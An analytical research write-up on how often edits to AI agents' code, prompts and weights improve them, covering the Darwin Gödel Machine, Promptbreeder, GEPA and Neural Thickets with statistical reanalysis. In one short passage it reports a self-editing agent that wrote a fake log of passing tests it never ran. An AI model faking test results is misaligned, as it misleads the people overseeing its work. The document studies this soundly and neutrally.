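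Suppose a parent failed 30 of the tasks that its child attempted, and the child solves three of those 30. If the chosen task had no influence on the edit, it has a 10% chance of being among the three. Adding these chances over the edits from all six runs gives the expected number of chosen tasks solved. The children solved 8.3% of the chosen tasks and 11.6% of their parents' other failures.

Rong He used a series of bets, similar to ZayxShawn's rule for accepting edits, to test whether the chosen task steered the edit. The stake had to reach 20 to count as evidence that it did, but it ended at 0.15. An approximate calculation suggests that if choosing a task had raised its chance of repair by 8 percentage points, a standard test would have detected this 89% of the time. A smaller effect could have gone unnoticed.

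The model proposing the edit might instead have learned something about a type of task. On Polyglot, a child might then do better on other tasks in the same programming language as the chosen one. Children repaired the parent's other failures in that language at a rate 6.0 points higher than its failures in other languages, but choosing the task at random would have produced a gap of 5.4 points.

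The edits may still have been useful, since an edit that fixes a cause shared by every failure would help the chosen task no more than the others. Many failures may also be hard to fix by changing the scaffold. About 17% of an agent's failures in the main run showed clear signs of a scaffold problem, such as an empty answer or a conversation that had grown too long for the model.

Broad goals written by people didn't produce larger gains either. In some SWE-bench attempts, the system based its edit on a goal such as "solve context length" instead of a failed task. These edits raised the score by 0.34 points on average, compared with 0.33 for edits based on a failed task.

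Ignoring failed edits can also make the context-length goal look more effective than the evidence supports. Every child that survived testing on at least 50 tasks hit the length limit less often than its parent. But only 18% of attempts with this goal produced such a child, compared with 40% of other attempts. Counting all attempts, Rong He found only weak evidence that the goal helped.

### Compounding or selection?

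Zhang and colleagues attribute the rise partly to compounding. Changing an agent's code is a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at editing itself. Sakana AI's summary of the work, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, says that self-modification speeds up the system's learning. The main evidence is that the self-editing run reached 50%, compared with 39% for the run with a fixed editor.

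Selection is a simpler explanation. Even if edits are as likely to hurt as to help, a system can improve by building on the ones that help. If the effects of edits average zero with a real spread of 6.4 points, the best of 39 children of one parent would gain about 14 points on average. Its children would inherit most of that gain, and the best of them could add to it.

Rong He simulated each run 2,000 times to see whether this would be enough. The simulated edits had an average effect of zero, and the spread, noise and share of working agents came from the logs. The gains and losses shrank as agents had less room to improve. The simulation used the Darwin Gödel Machine's own rules for choosing parents and admitting children to the archive.

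| Run | Best score observed | Median simulated best | Range of the middle 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-editing with an archive | 50% | 51% | 37–65% |
| Original agent edits all descendants | 39% | 44% | 31–59% |
| Self-editing without an archive | 23% | 24% | 23–27% |

Selection among edits with no average benefit is therefore enough to produce the rise. This doesn't prove that selection caused it, because the simulation's settings came from the same runs it reproduces. The match in the last row is also weak evidence, because no edit had any real effect in the simulation of that run.

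The simulation also weakens the main evidence for compounding. The simulated ranges for the first two kinds of run overlap so much that an 11-point gap between one run of each could easily be luck. It would take several runs of each kind to show that self-editing helps.

The run without an archive is a more direct test of the edits, because selection couldn't discard the ones that lowered the score. If its 25 working edits had each added 1.1 points, the score would have risen by about 27 points. The highest score in the run was only 3.3 points above the start. Rong He estimates that this result rules out an average gain of more than about half a point per edit. But edits in this run changed the score much less than in the other two, for unclear reasons, so their average may not apply to the main run.

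If gains compounded, better agents should make better edits. In the main run, edits to higher-scoring parents didn't produce larger gains, and the average change fell by 2.1 points for every ten generations. A better editor might still gain less because the easy improvements were gone, so this measure can't fully separate an agent's editing skill from its room to improve.

Other researchers have questioned the link between coding and self-improvement. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, compared each agent's score with the best score any of its descendants reached. In their runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was only 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot. *Hyperagents* (2026) points out that people designed the step that turns a failure into instructions, and that the Darwin Gödel Machine can't change it. Better coding therefore leads to better self-editing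 only if the two skills are closely related.

### Why did self-editing agents break less often?

Rong He did find one advantage of self-editing, which was that a larger share of attempts produced a working agent. On SWE-bench, the two runs had similar shares in the first half, but the self-editing run's share was higher in the second half.

| Editor | First half | Second half | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
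| The agent itself | 43% | 55% | 49% |
| The original agent | 42% | 23% | 33% |

On Polyglot the gap was larger, at 75% for self-editing and 23% for the original agent. Across both benchmarks, each 10-point rise in the parent's score cut the odds of a working child by about 60% when the original agent did the editing, but raised them by about 30% with self-editing. The difference between these trends is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

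Better tools are one likely reason. The original agent could only ever replace whole files, which becomes riskier as the code grows. Many of its descendants could make small changes, and an agent that edits itself can use the tools it has inherited.

Selection may also have favored agents that were hard to break. Rong He compares the result to the evolution of mutational robustness, in which lineages come to tolerate mutations better. But if the agents' code had become more robust, the original agent should also have found it easier to edit, but it broke the code more often. The logs are therefore more consistent with agents getting better at editing than with their code getting sturdier. A direct test would be to have early and late agents make the same changes to the same code.

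This advantage compounds only to a limited extent. Self-editing produced about 1.5 times as many working agents per attempt on SWE-bench, so there were more agents to select from. But if 43% of an agent's children work at the start, that share can grow by at most a factor of 2.3 before it reaches 100%.

Agents could also be wrong about whether their edits worked. Sakana AI describes an agent that wrote a fake log of passing tests it had never run, then treated its changes as tested.

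### Editing an agent's helper library

The Darwin Gödel Machine's logs can't show why a particular edit failed, because nobody knows which faults its agents had. Rong He therefore built a simpler agent with known faults. It writes short Python programs to answer questions about a made-up shop, such as how much a customer paid in a given period. The programs call five helper functions, and a small language model can edit both the functions and the guide that explains how to use them.

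One version of the agent had no planted bugs and answered 59% of the questions correctly. Another version had three planted bugs, including a function that read only the first page of a customer's orders, and answered 35% correctly. The editor saw a failed question, the agent's program and the correct answer. It then either rewrote the whole library and guide or changed one part that the experimenter chose.

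Of 360 whole rewrites, 357 worked, but 186 of those reproduced the agent exactly. At least half of the attempts were therefore neutral, and at most 48% could have been beneficial. If many of the Darwin Gödel Machine's edits also did nothing, the 28-in-100 estimate for it would be too high.

The table shows average results when the editor saw the failed question itself. The last two columns cover questions the editor never saw.

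| Edit | Fixed the failed question | Correct answers broken | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rewrite | 15% | 0.3% | +4.4 points |
| One chosen part | 56% | 4.7% | +11.2 points |

The edits to one part were riskier but much more useful. They had an unfair advantage, because the experimenter usually chose the function whose correct version would change the answer, while a real editor would have to find the fault first. Even the version without planted bugs improved by 9.8 points when the editor changed one part, mostly because the editor corrected mistakes such as comparing dollars with cents.

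Seeing a different failure of the same type helped about as much as seeing the failed question, because the two failures usually had the same cause. Seeing a failure of another type helped much less. A useful edit can therefore help the failure that prompted it no more than it helps others of the same type, which is a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from the Darwin Gödel Machine's 12 repairs.

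### The Huxley–Gödel and Mendel Gödel Machines

Later systems changed how the search chooses parents and what the editor sees. The Huxley–Gödel Machine rates a potential parent by the combined results of its descendants, so an agent with a modest score can remain a parent if its descendants do well. In tests by Wang and colleagues, each system started with the same agent, which solved 40% of 60 SWE-bench tasks, and was limited to 800 task attempts. The Huxley–Gödel Machine reached 56.7% and the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3%, a difference of two tasks.

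The system also tests agents one task at a time and gives more attempts to the promising ones. This makes the search for a good agent more efficient, but it makes it harder to tell how much each edit changed performance and what share of the edits helped. In a run of 800 task attempts, the system's rule for creating agents allows about 800^0.6, or 55, agents. Each agent gets about 15 attempts on average, so the standard error of a typical score is about 13 points.

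*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets the editor use more evidence than a single failure. The editor can also see how the same agent did on two tasks, or how two agents from different lineages did on the same task. Each run made 24 edits and used 200 task attempts.

| Benchmark (60 tasks) | Starting agent | Huxley–Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
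| Polyglot | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |

The theory behind the design shows how better evidence could raise the fraction of edits that are beneficial. In this theory, an agent is a list of features, each right or wrong, and a task succeeds only if all the features it needs are right. Suppose a failed task needs five features and one is wrong. An editor that picks one of the five at random has a 20% chance of finding the fault. If a comparison with a successful agent rules out three of the features, the chance rises to 50%.

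The results fit this idea. On Polyglot, the final score fell to 79.7% without comparisons between tasks and to 74.6% without comparisons between agents. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited the number of repeated runs, so luck may explain part of these differences. They also assume in their simulations that comparisons make successful repairs more likely, and the simulations don't measure how often an actual edit helped.

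The improvements carried over to some new tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that was not used in the search, the agent from the Polyglot run scored 26.7%, compared with 16.7% for the starting agent and 13.3% for the Huxley–Gödel Machine's agent.

A system could also try to predict which edits will help before testing them. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) describes a method that uses the results of 96 edits to score later ones. On HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, the method had the highest average score with GPT-4o. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it did about as well as keeping the best of the 96 edits.

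### Organon edits both programs and itself

The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes to an agent from changes to the program it is working on. *Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that makes both. It makes up to 100 attempts to find a better program for a given task, and can stop between batches to revise its own search method, tools and memory.

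In seven of 21 runs, none of the programs the agent produced before its first self-revision was better than the starting program. Across all 21 runs, at least 14 of the 90 attempts at this stage beat the starting program, and the seven runs without a success included only 30 of those attempts. About seven runs would be expected to have no success even if every attempt had a 25% chance. In one run, seven of the first eight attempts failed because of how the testing program handled an indented line of code.

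In one run, an agent worked on a programming contest problem and compared each new program with its parent. This gives a direct count of beneficial edits by size.

| Lines changed | Edits that improved the parent | Average score relative to the parent |
|---|---|---|
| 20 or fewer | 11 of 18 (61%) | 1.013 |
| 20 to 140 | 24 of 61 (39%) | 1.06 |
| More than 140 | 1 of 11 (9%) | 0.68 |

Of the 90 edits, 36 (40%) improved the program. The pattern fits Fisher's model, in which small changes help most often but medium-sized ones make more progress on average. But the agent didn't choose edit sizes at random, so the larger edits may also have been attempts at harder changes. The edits were also to a contest program, and such edits are probably easier to get right than edits to an agent.

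The results give less evidence about whether Organon's edits to itself helped. It made between 2 and 22 self-revisions per run, with a median of 11. In 14 of the 21 runs, at least 70% of the improvement came after the first self-revision. But that revision typically came after only four attempts, so most of the improvement would probably have followed it whether or not it helped. Some self-revisions were clearly harmful, including one that accidentally made Organon keep the five worst programs and discard better ones. Organon later corrected that mistake, and in 12 of the 21 runs it withdrew or reversed at least one change to itself.

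## How often does an edit to a prompt improve the agent?

Edits to a prompt rarely stop an agent from working, whereas edits to its code often do. The share of prompt edits that improve the agent therefore depends mostly on how often an edit that leaves the agent working helps rather than harms it.

### Edits that keep the meaning

The mildest edits change a prompt's appearance but not its meaning. Rong He made ten versions of each starting prompt that differed only in whitespace, which changes how the text splits into tokens. On 240 questions not used in the editing, these versions changed the score by −0.4 to +1.7 points for the small model Qwen3-4B and by −1.7 to +4.2 points for Phi-4-mini. The largest change, +4.2 points, equals ten questions. Running the same prompts twice on 180 questions changed only two results, so variation between runs alone is unlikely to explain a ten-question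 change.

Sclar and colleagues showed in 2024 that changing only a prompt's formatting can greatly change a model's accuracy, as Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) recount in *SAGE*.

Paraphrasing a prompt seems to make little difference on average. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet repeatedly rephrase a short prompt without changing its meaning, with 30 trials on each of three tests: expert science questions, logic puzzles about who is lying, and arithmetic with invented operators. The rephrased prompts did about as well as the originals on all three, although individual versions may have done better or worse.

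Adding harmless-looking text to a prompt can sharply reduce accuracy. In *GEPA*, a search for the worst prompt added trivia, such as the fact that honey never spoils, to a short instruction. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied the placeholder for the final answer instead of filling it in. The search selected for failures, so this result doesn't show how often such additions do this much harm.

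An edit can also greatly affect one measure and leave another unchanged. In *Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) evolved the rules file that a coding agent reads before each task. A model reworded the rules, reordered or combined steps, and varied the style. On one benchmark, the evolved rules cut the length of GPT-5.3-Codex's programs by over 60% without lowering the share that passed their tests. The search rewarded short programs, so these edits counted as beneficial, though they would count as neutral by the usual measure, the pass rate.

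### Revising a sound prompt and a faulty one

In Rong He's first experiment, Qwen3-4B revised its own instructions, starting from either a sound three-line prompt or a faulty version with three bad rules added. Two of those rules, rounding arithmetic results to the nearest ten and writing counts in words, did harm. Before each rewrite, the model saw one failed question with the agent's response and the correct answer, the name of a weak category, or no evidence at all.

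| Starting prompt | What the editor saw | Working edits | Edits that beat the parent | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound (79% correct) | A failed question | 27 | 4 | −19.0 |
| Sound | A weak category | 6 | 0 | −38.4 |
| Sound | No evidence | 3 | 0 | −35.4 |
| Faulty (53% correct) | A failed question | 28 | 21 | +5.4 |
| Faulty | A weak category | 6 | 3 | −1.2 |
| Faulty | No evidence | 4 | 1 | −12.4 |

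An edit raises the score only if it fixes more failures than it causes. After seeing a failed question, the editor of the sound prompt fixed on average about 10 of that prompt's 37 failures but broke about 44 of its 143 correct answers. The editor of the faulty prompt fixed about 21 of 84 failures and broke about 11 of 96 correct answers.

The repair rates were similar, at 28% and 25%, but the sound prompt had far more correct answers that an edit could break. At those rates, an edit to the sound prompt helps only if it breaks fewer than about 7% of the correct answers, while an edit to the faulty prompt can break up to 22% and still help. An editor that is just as good at fixing failures therefore has to be more careful when the prompt is better.

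### The line that caused much of the damage

Both prompts told the model to keep its reasoning under 150 words and to end with a line of the form "Answer:" followed by the answer. Many rewrites of the sound prompt changed that line. Across the 27 edits made after seeing a failed question, the agent lost 1,201 correct answers, and 58% of these losses were failures of form:

- In 30% of cases the agent reached the length limit before giving an answer.
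- In 16% it gave the answer in another format.
- In 12% it finished without an answer line.

In the other 42%, the agent gave a different answer.

Nine of the 27 edits kept the line word for word. They lowered the score by 4.9 points on average, and three of them beat the parent. The 18 edits that rewrote the line lowered the score by 26.0 points on average, and only one beat the parent. The editor decided which edits kept the line, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. More lenient scoring removed about half of the overall loss, which also suggests that much of the loss came from formatting.

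The faulty prompt fared better partly because the editor had something specific to change. It usually changed only the rule it identified as the likely problem, and it kept the format line in 24 of 28 edits. When given the sound prompt, it usually rewrote everything.

Even then, the editor often misunderstood the fault. In 18 cases a bad rule had caused the failure, and the editor never described the rule as wrong. It limited the rounding rule in five of six cases, which fixed those failures. The other 12 failures came from a rule to write counts in words, and none of the editor's changes repaired even half of the failures that this rule caused. In six of those 12 cases, it wrote that the agent hadn't followed the rule, when the agent had followed it and lost the point as a result. Giving the editor explicit permission to change such rules made little difference.

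### Protecting the format line

In the second experiment, the program around the model added the format line, so the editor couldn't change it. Qwen3-4B's edits to the sound prompt lowered its score by only 0.2 to 1.0 points on average, depending on the feedback and on how much the editor could change. The edits broke 5% to 7% of correct answers, compared with 31% in the first experiment. The two experiments also used different questions and organized the instructions differently, so protecting the format line may not explain the whole improvement.

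These average losses are no larger than the effects of changing whitespace. The typical edit to the sound prompt had gone from very harmful to roughly neutral, but it still didn't help.

Edits to a faulty prompt gained 2.2 to 4.4 points on average. The prompt had only one bad rule, rounding to the nearest ten, because it was the only one of Rong He's ten candidates that lowered accuracy in its category by at least 30 points. Neither model followed rules that contradicted basic facts, such as treating a week as six days, so some edits that look harmful are neutral.

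The results also depended on the model. Phi-4-mini's edits broke 13% to 17% of correct answers, and their average effect across both prompts ranged from −0.4 to +2.2 points. Qwen3-4B's edits to the faulty prompt gained 7.7 points when the editor chose one of seven parts to rewrite, compared with 3.6 when it rewrote the whole prompt. Phi-4-mini gained nothing from this restriction.

### First rewrites and later rewrites

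Hu and Tang provide the most direct measurements of how often a prompt edit helps, because in some runs they scored every rewrite on 600 questions that the search never used. Each small Qwen model started with a one-sentence instruction. In each round, the model received four of its failures and wrote four new versions of the instruction.

On a test that sorts questions into 50 types, 75% to 100% of first-round rewrites improved on the original sentence. In later rounds, across all the tests, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the version they replaced. These later rewrites lowered scores by an average of 0.2 to 13.5 points, depending on the setting, and a few were catastrophic. Using a stronger model as the editor changed these figures little.

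A one-sentence prompt leaves out a lot of useful guidance, so almost any sensible expansion can help. Later rewrites have less guidance left to add and can damage more of what already works, as with Rong He's sound prompt. The 4% to 39% range counts any increase in score as an improvement, but each measured effect has a standard error of 1.5 to 2 points. Some of these improvements are probably noise, so the share of clearly useful edits is lower.

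### How Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt make edits

Prompt-evolution systems produce many edits. *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) evolved a population of 50 units, each containing two prompts and an instruction for changing them. The system scores each unit on 100 random questions, compares two units, and replaces the worse one with an edited copy of the better one. The copy enters the population whether or not it beats its parent.

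Promptbreeder also edits its own editing instructions. The table shows how often each type of edit produced a child that scored higher than its parent on school mathematics problems.

| Type of edit | What the model works from | Children that beat the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-order hyper-mutation | A newly written editing instruction | 42% |
| Lineage-based | Earlier winners in the same lineage | 26% |
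| First-order hyper-mutation | A revised editing instruction | 23% |
| Ranked population | The current prompts in order of score | 12.7% |
| Direct | One prompt, or only the problem description | 12% |
| Unranked population | The current prompts in random order | 10.7% |
| Lamarckian | Correct worked solutions | 6.3% |

The simple average of these rates is 19%. The rate also depended on the wording of the editing instruction. "Please summarise and improve the following instruction" produced a better prompt 24% of the time, while "A list of 100 hints" did so 3.4% of the time.

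Chance alone can produce a high rate, so these rates are not reliable estimates of the fraction of edits that are beneficial. Suppose the two competing prompts and the child are equally good, and the system compares the child's score with its parent's winning score. The child beats its parent only if it has the highest of three equally uncertain scores, which happens about one time in three. Only the most successful type of edit exceeded that rate. The low rates are more informative because they suggest that most edits of those types were harmful.

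Guo and colleagues developed EvoPrompt at the same time as Promptbreeder. EvoPrompt uses fixed editing instructions. According to Fernando and colleagues, it mutates prompts, combines them, and changes the parts where two parent prompts differ. It starts from a population of prompts that people wrote for the task, while Promptbreeder starts from a short problem description.

### What GEPA's acceptance rate can show

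GEPA makes more use of evidence from failures. It runs the agent on a small batch of tasks and shows a model the record of the run, including feedback such as error messages. The model then rewrites one of the agent's prompts. If the new version passes GEPA's test on the same batch, GEPA tests it on a larger set of tasks.

The first batch can be as small as three tasks, as it was in the 16 runs that *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) describes. The table gives the chance that a new version solves more of the three tasks than its parent, assuming that the parent solves 70% of tasks and that every attempt is independent.

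| New version's true success rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 60% | 24% |
| 70% | 33% |
| 80% | 42% |

This test would let through nearly a quarter of edits that lower the score by 10 points and reject more than half of those that raise it by 10. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so parent and child would tie more often and the pass rates would be lower. The test mainly saves money by rejecting some bad edits before the larger evaluation. An acceptance rate of around 30% could therefore result from very different fractions of beneficial edits.

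Few runs are published with both the number of edits tried and the number kept. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), a system called SkillOpt accepted 3 of 20 edits on a mathematics test. *GEPA-Curator* (2026) describes a web agent whose final prompt was saved as candidate 27 in round 96. If the system numbers saved prompts in order and tries one edit per round, it had kept about 28% of its edits by then. Rong He's eight-step loops kept 38% to 43% of edits, but their rule also accepted edits that left the score unchanged.

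A test can be more reliable without scoring every edit on every task. *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that compares a batch of edits with their shared parent on tasks in random order and stops once the evidence is strong enough. The method can also conclude that no edit in the batch is good enough. In six runs where a model rewrote its own prompt, the method needed an average of 19.4% of the possible scores and made no wrong decisions.

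### Do similar prompts get similar scores?

If small changes in a prompt's meaning caused only small changes in its score, an editor could improve it step by step. Zhu and colleagues tested this with prompts from their searches on three tasks. An embedding model turned each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and they measured the distance between every pair. They then fitted a curve in which the correlation between two prompts' scores falls with distance *d* as

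*ρ*(*d*) = e^(−*d*/*a*),

where a larger *a* means that similarity in meaning predicts similarity in score over a longer distance.

The last column of the table gives a lower limit on the typical score difference between two prompts at a distance of 0.1. It equals √(2*σ*²(1 − *ρ*)), where *σ*² is the total variance in the fitted curve.

| Task | *a* | Correlation at distance 0.1 | Correlation at distance 0.3 | Typical difference at 0.1 (points) |
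|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing financial formulas | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 5.5 |
| Operating everyday apps | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 6.7 |
| Labeling financial terms | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 2.3 |

On the labeling task, fairly different prompts got similar scores, partly because a rule that separates two easily confused labels often helps with related labels. On the other two tasks, even a modest change in meaning made the score much harder to predict. In Fisher's model, the same change in wording is a larger mutation on those tasks, so it should help less often when the parent prompt is already good.

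The study included only prompts that had at some point ranked in the top two, so it left out most of the failures. It also compared all pairs of prompts, not only parents with their children. Noise probably adds to the differences on the app task, where each score came from just 90 training tasks.

### Nineteen edits tested on real users

Zhu and colleagues also tested prompt edits on users of Ash, a mental-health chatbot. They measured fitness by the share of users who returned the next day. Over eight rounds, they compared 19 edited prompts with the version in use at the time. After allowing for noise, they estimated that the edits raised the return rate by an average of 1.0% relative to its existing level, with a standard deviation of 1.9%. The typical standard error for a single edit was larger, at about 3%.

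If the real effects follow a normal curve, about 71% of the edits raised the return rate, and about 30% raised it by more than 2%. With only 19 noisy measurements, the 71% figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 90%. Clinical experts reviewed every prompt before users saw it, so the calculation leaves out any edits they rejected.

This higher share doesn't necessarily mean the edits were better than those in the benchmark studies. Claude-based agents made the chatbot edits after analyzing users' conversations, and the prompt had never gone through this process before. Return rates also measure something different from accuracy. One edit that made the chatbot's replies shorter had an acceptable effect on returns but raised the share of sycophantic messages from 2.7% to 13.8%, so the developers rejected it.

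### Does feedback make edits better?

Feedback can help an editor fix the particular failure it is shown. In Rong He's first experiment, edits to the sound prompt fixed the question the editor had been shown in 14 of 27 cases, compared with 7.6 expected by chance. The Darwin Gödel Machine's edits showed no such targeting. In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B fixed a question 20 percentage points more often when shown that failure than when shown another from the same category. For Phi-4-mini, the difference was 7 points and not statistically significant.

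But more relevant feedback hardly changed the overall score. When Qwen3-4B rewrote the whole prompt, accuracy on new questions rose by an average of 1.3 points if the model had seen the specific failure, 1.4 if it had seen another from the same category, and 1.0 if it had seen one from a different category. Fixing one question adds little to the overall score unless other questions fail for the same reason.

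Melcer and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet revise a prompt over ten rounds, after showing it how the agent had answered three questions and what the correct answers were. Replacing the correct answers with deliberately wrong ones did not significantly lower accuracy on any of the three tests. Leaving the answers out lowered accuracy significantly only on the logic puzzles.

Their explanation is that most useful edits gave advice that wasn't specific to any question, such as to reason step by step or keep the answer short. One of the best prompts for the logic puzzles told the agent that every puzzle has a definite answer. This false claim came from another model's mistaken critique. It helped because the agent answered "unknown" too often, and that answer was rarely correct.

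The experiment can't rule out a moderate benefit from correct answers. With 30 trials per condition, each comparison had a 79% chance of detecting a large effect (0.8 standard deviations). That chance was 12% when the system tested several new prompts and kept the best, with only five trials.

Seeing examples did help the editor. When Melcer and colleagues asked it to improve the prompt without examples, accuracy rose on the science and arithmetic tests but appears to have fallen on the logic puzzles. It did significantly better on the arithmetic and the puzzles when it saw examples with correct answers.

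More elaborate diagnosis adds less. Zhu and colleagues compared an editor that saw only a summary of errors with a team of agents that wrote code to analyze the errors. On the three benchmark tasks, the final prompts differed by about one point on average, and the simpler method scored higher on one task. Both methods' prompts scored 6 to 19 points higher than the originals.

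## How often does a random change to a model's weights improve or break it?

Researchers often edit a model's weights by adding random noise, because few of its billions of weights mean anything on their own. Faults are therefore harder to find by reading the weights than by reading a prompt or a program.

### Solution density

In *Neural Thickets*, Yulu Gan and Phillip Isola measure the solution density, the share of random weight edits that help by at least a chosen margin. If θ stands for the model's weights and *s*(θ) for its score on a task, the density for a margin *m* is

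δ(*m*) = P[*s*(θ + ε) ≥ *s*(θ) + *m*],

where ε contains a separate random number for each weight, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

Gan and Isola set σ to 0.001, so a typical weight changes by about 0.001. The whole model moves a distance of about σ√*D*, where *D* is the number of weights, so the same σ moves a larger model farther. The distance is about 22 for a model with 0.5 billion weights and 179 for one with 32 billion.

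The experiment tested 500 edited copies of each of several Qwen2.5 models, which are open models from Alibaba. The tests were GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and Countdown, which requires combining given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. The table shows the share of copies that matched or beat their original model.

| Task | Smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) | Largest model (32 billion) |
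|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0% | 64% |
| Countdown | 8% | 60% |

### What would evaluation noise alone produce?

These shares include ties, and the paper's appendix gives a sampling temperature of 1 for the density measurements, so the scores are noisy.

Suppose a model solves 80% of problems on average, the test has 200 problems, and the edits do nothing. If the original solved exactly 160 problems, about 54% of the edited copies will match or beat it. If it solved 158, about 68% will, and if it solved 162, about 40% will. A longer test doesn't help much, because at any length, nearly two-thirds of the copies will match or beat an original that scores a third of a standard error below its true average.

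On their own, the 60% and 64% shares for the largest model are therefore compatible either with almost every edit being neutral or with most edits being slightly beneficial.

The 0% for the smallest model is more informative, because noise could produce it only if the original model had scored about three standard errors too high. Most of those edits therefore probably did harm. The trend from 0% to 64% is good evidence that larger models have greater mutational robustness, but much weaker evidence that they have more improvements close to their current weights.

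Requiring a larger gain removes most of the false improvements. In the example with 200 problems, only about 4% of unchanged copies would score at least 5 points above an original that scored at its true rate. Gan and Isola chart the density of improvements for several margins, including a gain of 5%, and it rises with model size for all of them. That is better evidence for their claim, but they don't state the exact shares.

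### Do the best copies stay better on new questions?

In *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026) tested smaller Qwen2.5 models. In each search, they made 1,000 noisy copies of a model, chose the one that scored highest on a selection set, and tested it once on other questions. The table shows average gains over the original model from five such searches, in percentage points.

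| Task and model size | Gain on the selection set | Gain on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 0.5 billion | +8.7 | +6.5 |
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | +13.6 | +2.4 |
| Countdown, 3 billion | +13.7 | +3.4 |
| GSM8K, 0.5 billion | +4.3 | +0.2 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | +7.3 | +4.6 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500), 1.5 billion | +5.3 | −1.2 |

Some of the improvements are real, but most of the apparent gain usually disappears on new questions. If 10% of edits had raised a model's true score by 5 points, the highest-scoring of 1,000 edited copies would usually have one of those edits. The chosen copy gained anything close to 5 points on new questions in only two of the six settings, so improvements of that size are probably rare in the other four.

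Much larger improvements exist but seem to be very rare. In one run of Bayesian optimization, which uses the results so far to choose the next edit, Cendra and colleagues found an edited copy of the 3-billion-parameter model that scored 34.5% on new Countdown questions, compared with 15.5% for the original. They never found that region again in later runs, even when they searched the same small subset of possible edits.

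Dufour and colleagues also tested single copies on new questions, using OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The original solved 67.7% of 200 new Countdown questions. Random copies averaged 69.4%, and copies from the 50 with the best selection scores averaged 69.7%, only 0.3 points more. The best copy gained 11 points on the selection set but only 2.4 on new questions. Random edits may have helped this model slightly on average, though the 1.7-point gain is only three or four questions.

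The same experiments show how misleading a density with no margin can be. Dufour and colleagues added noise to one matrix at a time in the model's first layer. For several of these matrices, 92% to 98% of the noisy copies beat the original on the selection set. The tests used no random sampling, so the original would get the same score every time, but that score could still have been low by chance on those questions. When two answers are almost equally likely, a tiny change to the weights can switch the model from one to the other, which has much the same effect as sampling a new answer.

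### Random edits to one part of a model

Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-WSP*, tested 352 single random edits to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that solves only about 12% of GSM8K problems. Each edit changed a block of numbers in one or two of the model's tensors (tables of weights), for example by setting them to zero or multiplying them by a constant. The researchers tested each edit separately on 128 questions and compared the result with a noise range. To set that range, they estimated how much the unedited model's score varies when it answers again, and took the middle 90% of those scores.

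On GSM8K, 24 edits scored above the range, 78 scored below it and 250 fell inside. A neutral edit has a 5% chance of scoring above the range and a 5% chance of scoring below it. If every edit with a real effect scored outside the range, the 250 edits inside are 90% of the *N* neutral edits, so *N* is about 278. The counts then imply the following breakdown.

| Class | Edits | Share |
|---|---|---|
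| Harmful | 64 | 18% |
| Neutral, or too small to detect | 278 | 79% |
| Beneficial | 10 | 3% |

The 3% could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 6%. The test was also too short to detect small effects.

At least one of the improvements was real. Ling and colleagues retested the best eight edits on 512 more questions. The edit that did best multiplied 4,096 weights by −2, and the model with that edit scored 22.3% on the standard GSM8K test.

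Such a crude edit could help because the model had an unusual fault. It often got stuck repeating itself, and failed to finish its answer within the length limit on about 90% of questions. Nearly all the answers that edits corrected were ones the original model had never finished, so any change that broke the repetition could raise the score. As in Rong He's experiments with a faulty prompt, edits could help by removing a fault that affected many answers. A model without such a fault would probably have fewer beneficial edits.

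### Do edited copies specialize?

Gan and Isola argue that the improved copies are specialists, which do better on some tasks and worse on others. They tested 500 edits on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming, putting the sentences of a story in order, and classifying chemical reactions. They ranked the copies on each task and calculated

*D* = 1 − (average correlation between the rankings on two tasks).

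*D* would be 0 if the same copies did well on every task and 1 if the rankings were unrelated. *D* rose with model size, which they interpret as more specialization in larger models.

Evaluation noise could produce the same trend. If no edit had any effect, the rankings would be random, their correlations would average about zero, and *D* would be about 1. Larger models tolerate the edits better, so more of their ranking is likely to be noise. Testing each copy on two different sets of questions from the same task would help to tell real specialists from noise, because a real specialist should rank highly on both.

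A small experiment in the same paper suggests how real specialists could arise. Gan and Isola trained a simple network to continue several kinds of curves, such as straight lines, sine waves and square waves, and then gave it the start of a straight line. The network often failed to identify the kind of curve, and adding noise to its weights pushed it toward one kind or another, so some of the 1,000 noisy copies continued the line much better than the original. A network trained only on straight lines was already nearly perfect, and noise couldn't improve it. Adding this kind of noise to an untrained network produced no good solutions.

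### Fifty noisy copies and a vote

The best results in *Neural Thickets* come from combining noisy copies of a model. The paper's method, RandOpt, makes up to 5,000 copies, tests each on 200 questions, keeps the best 50, and takes their most common answer. On Countdown, it raised the score of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B from 10.8% to 63.6%.

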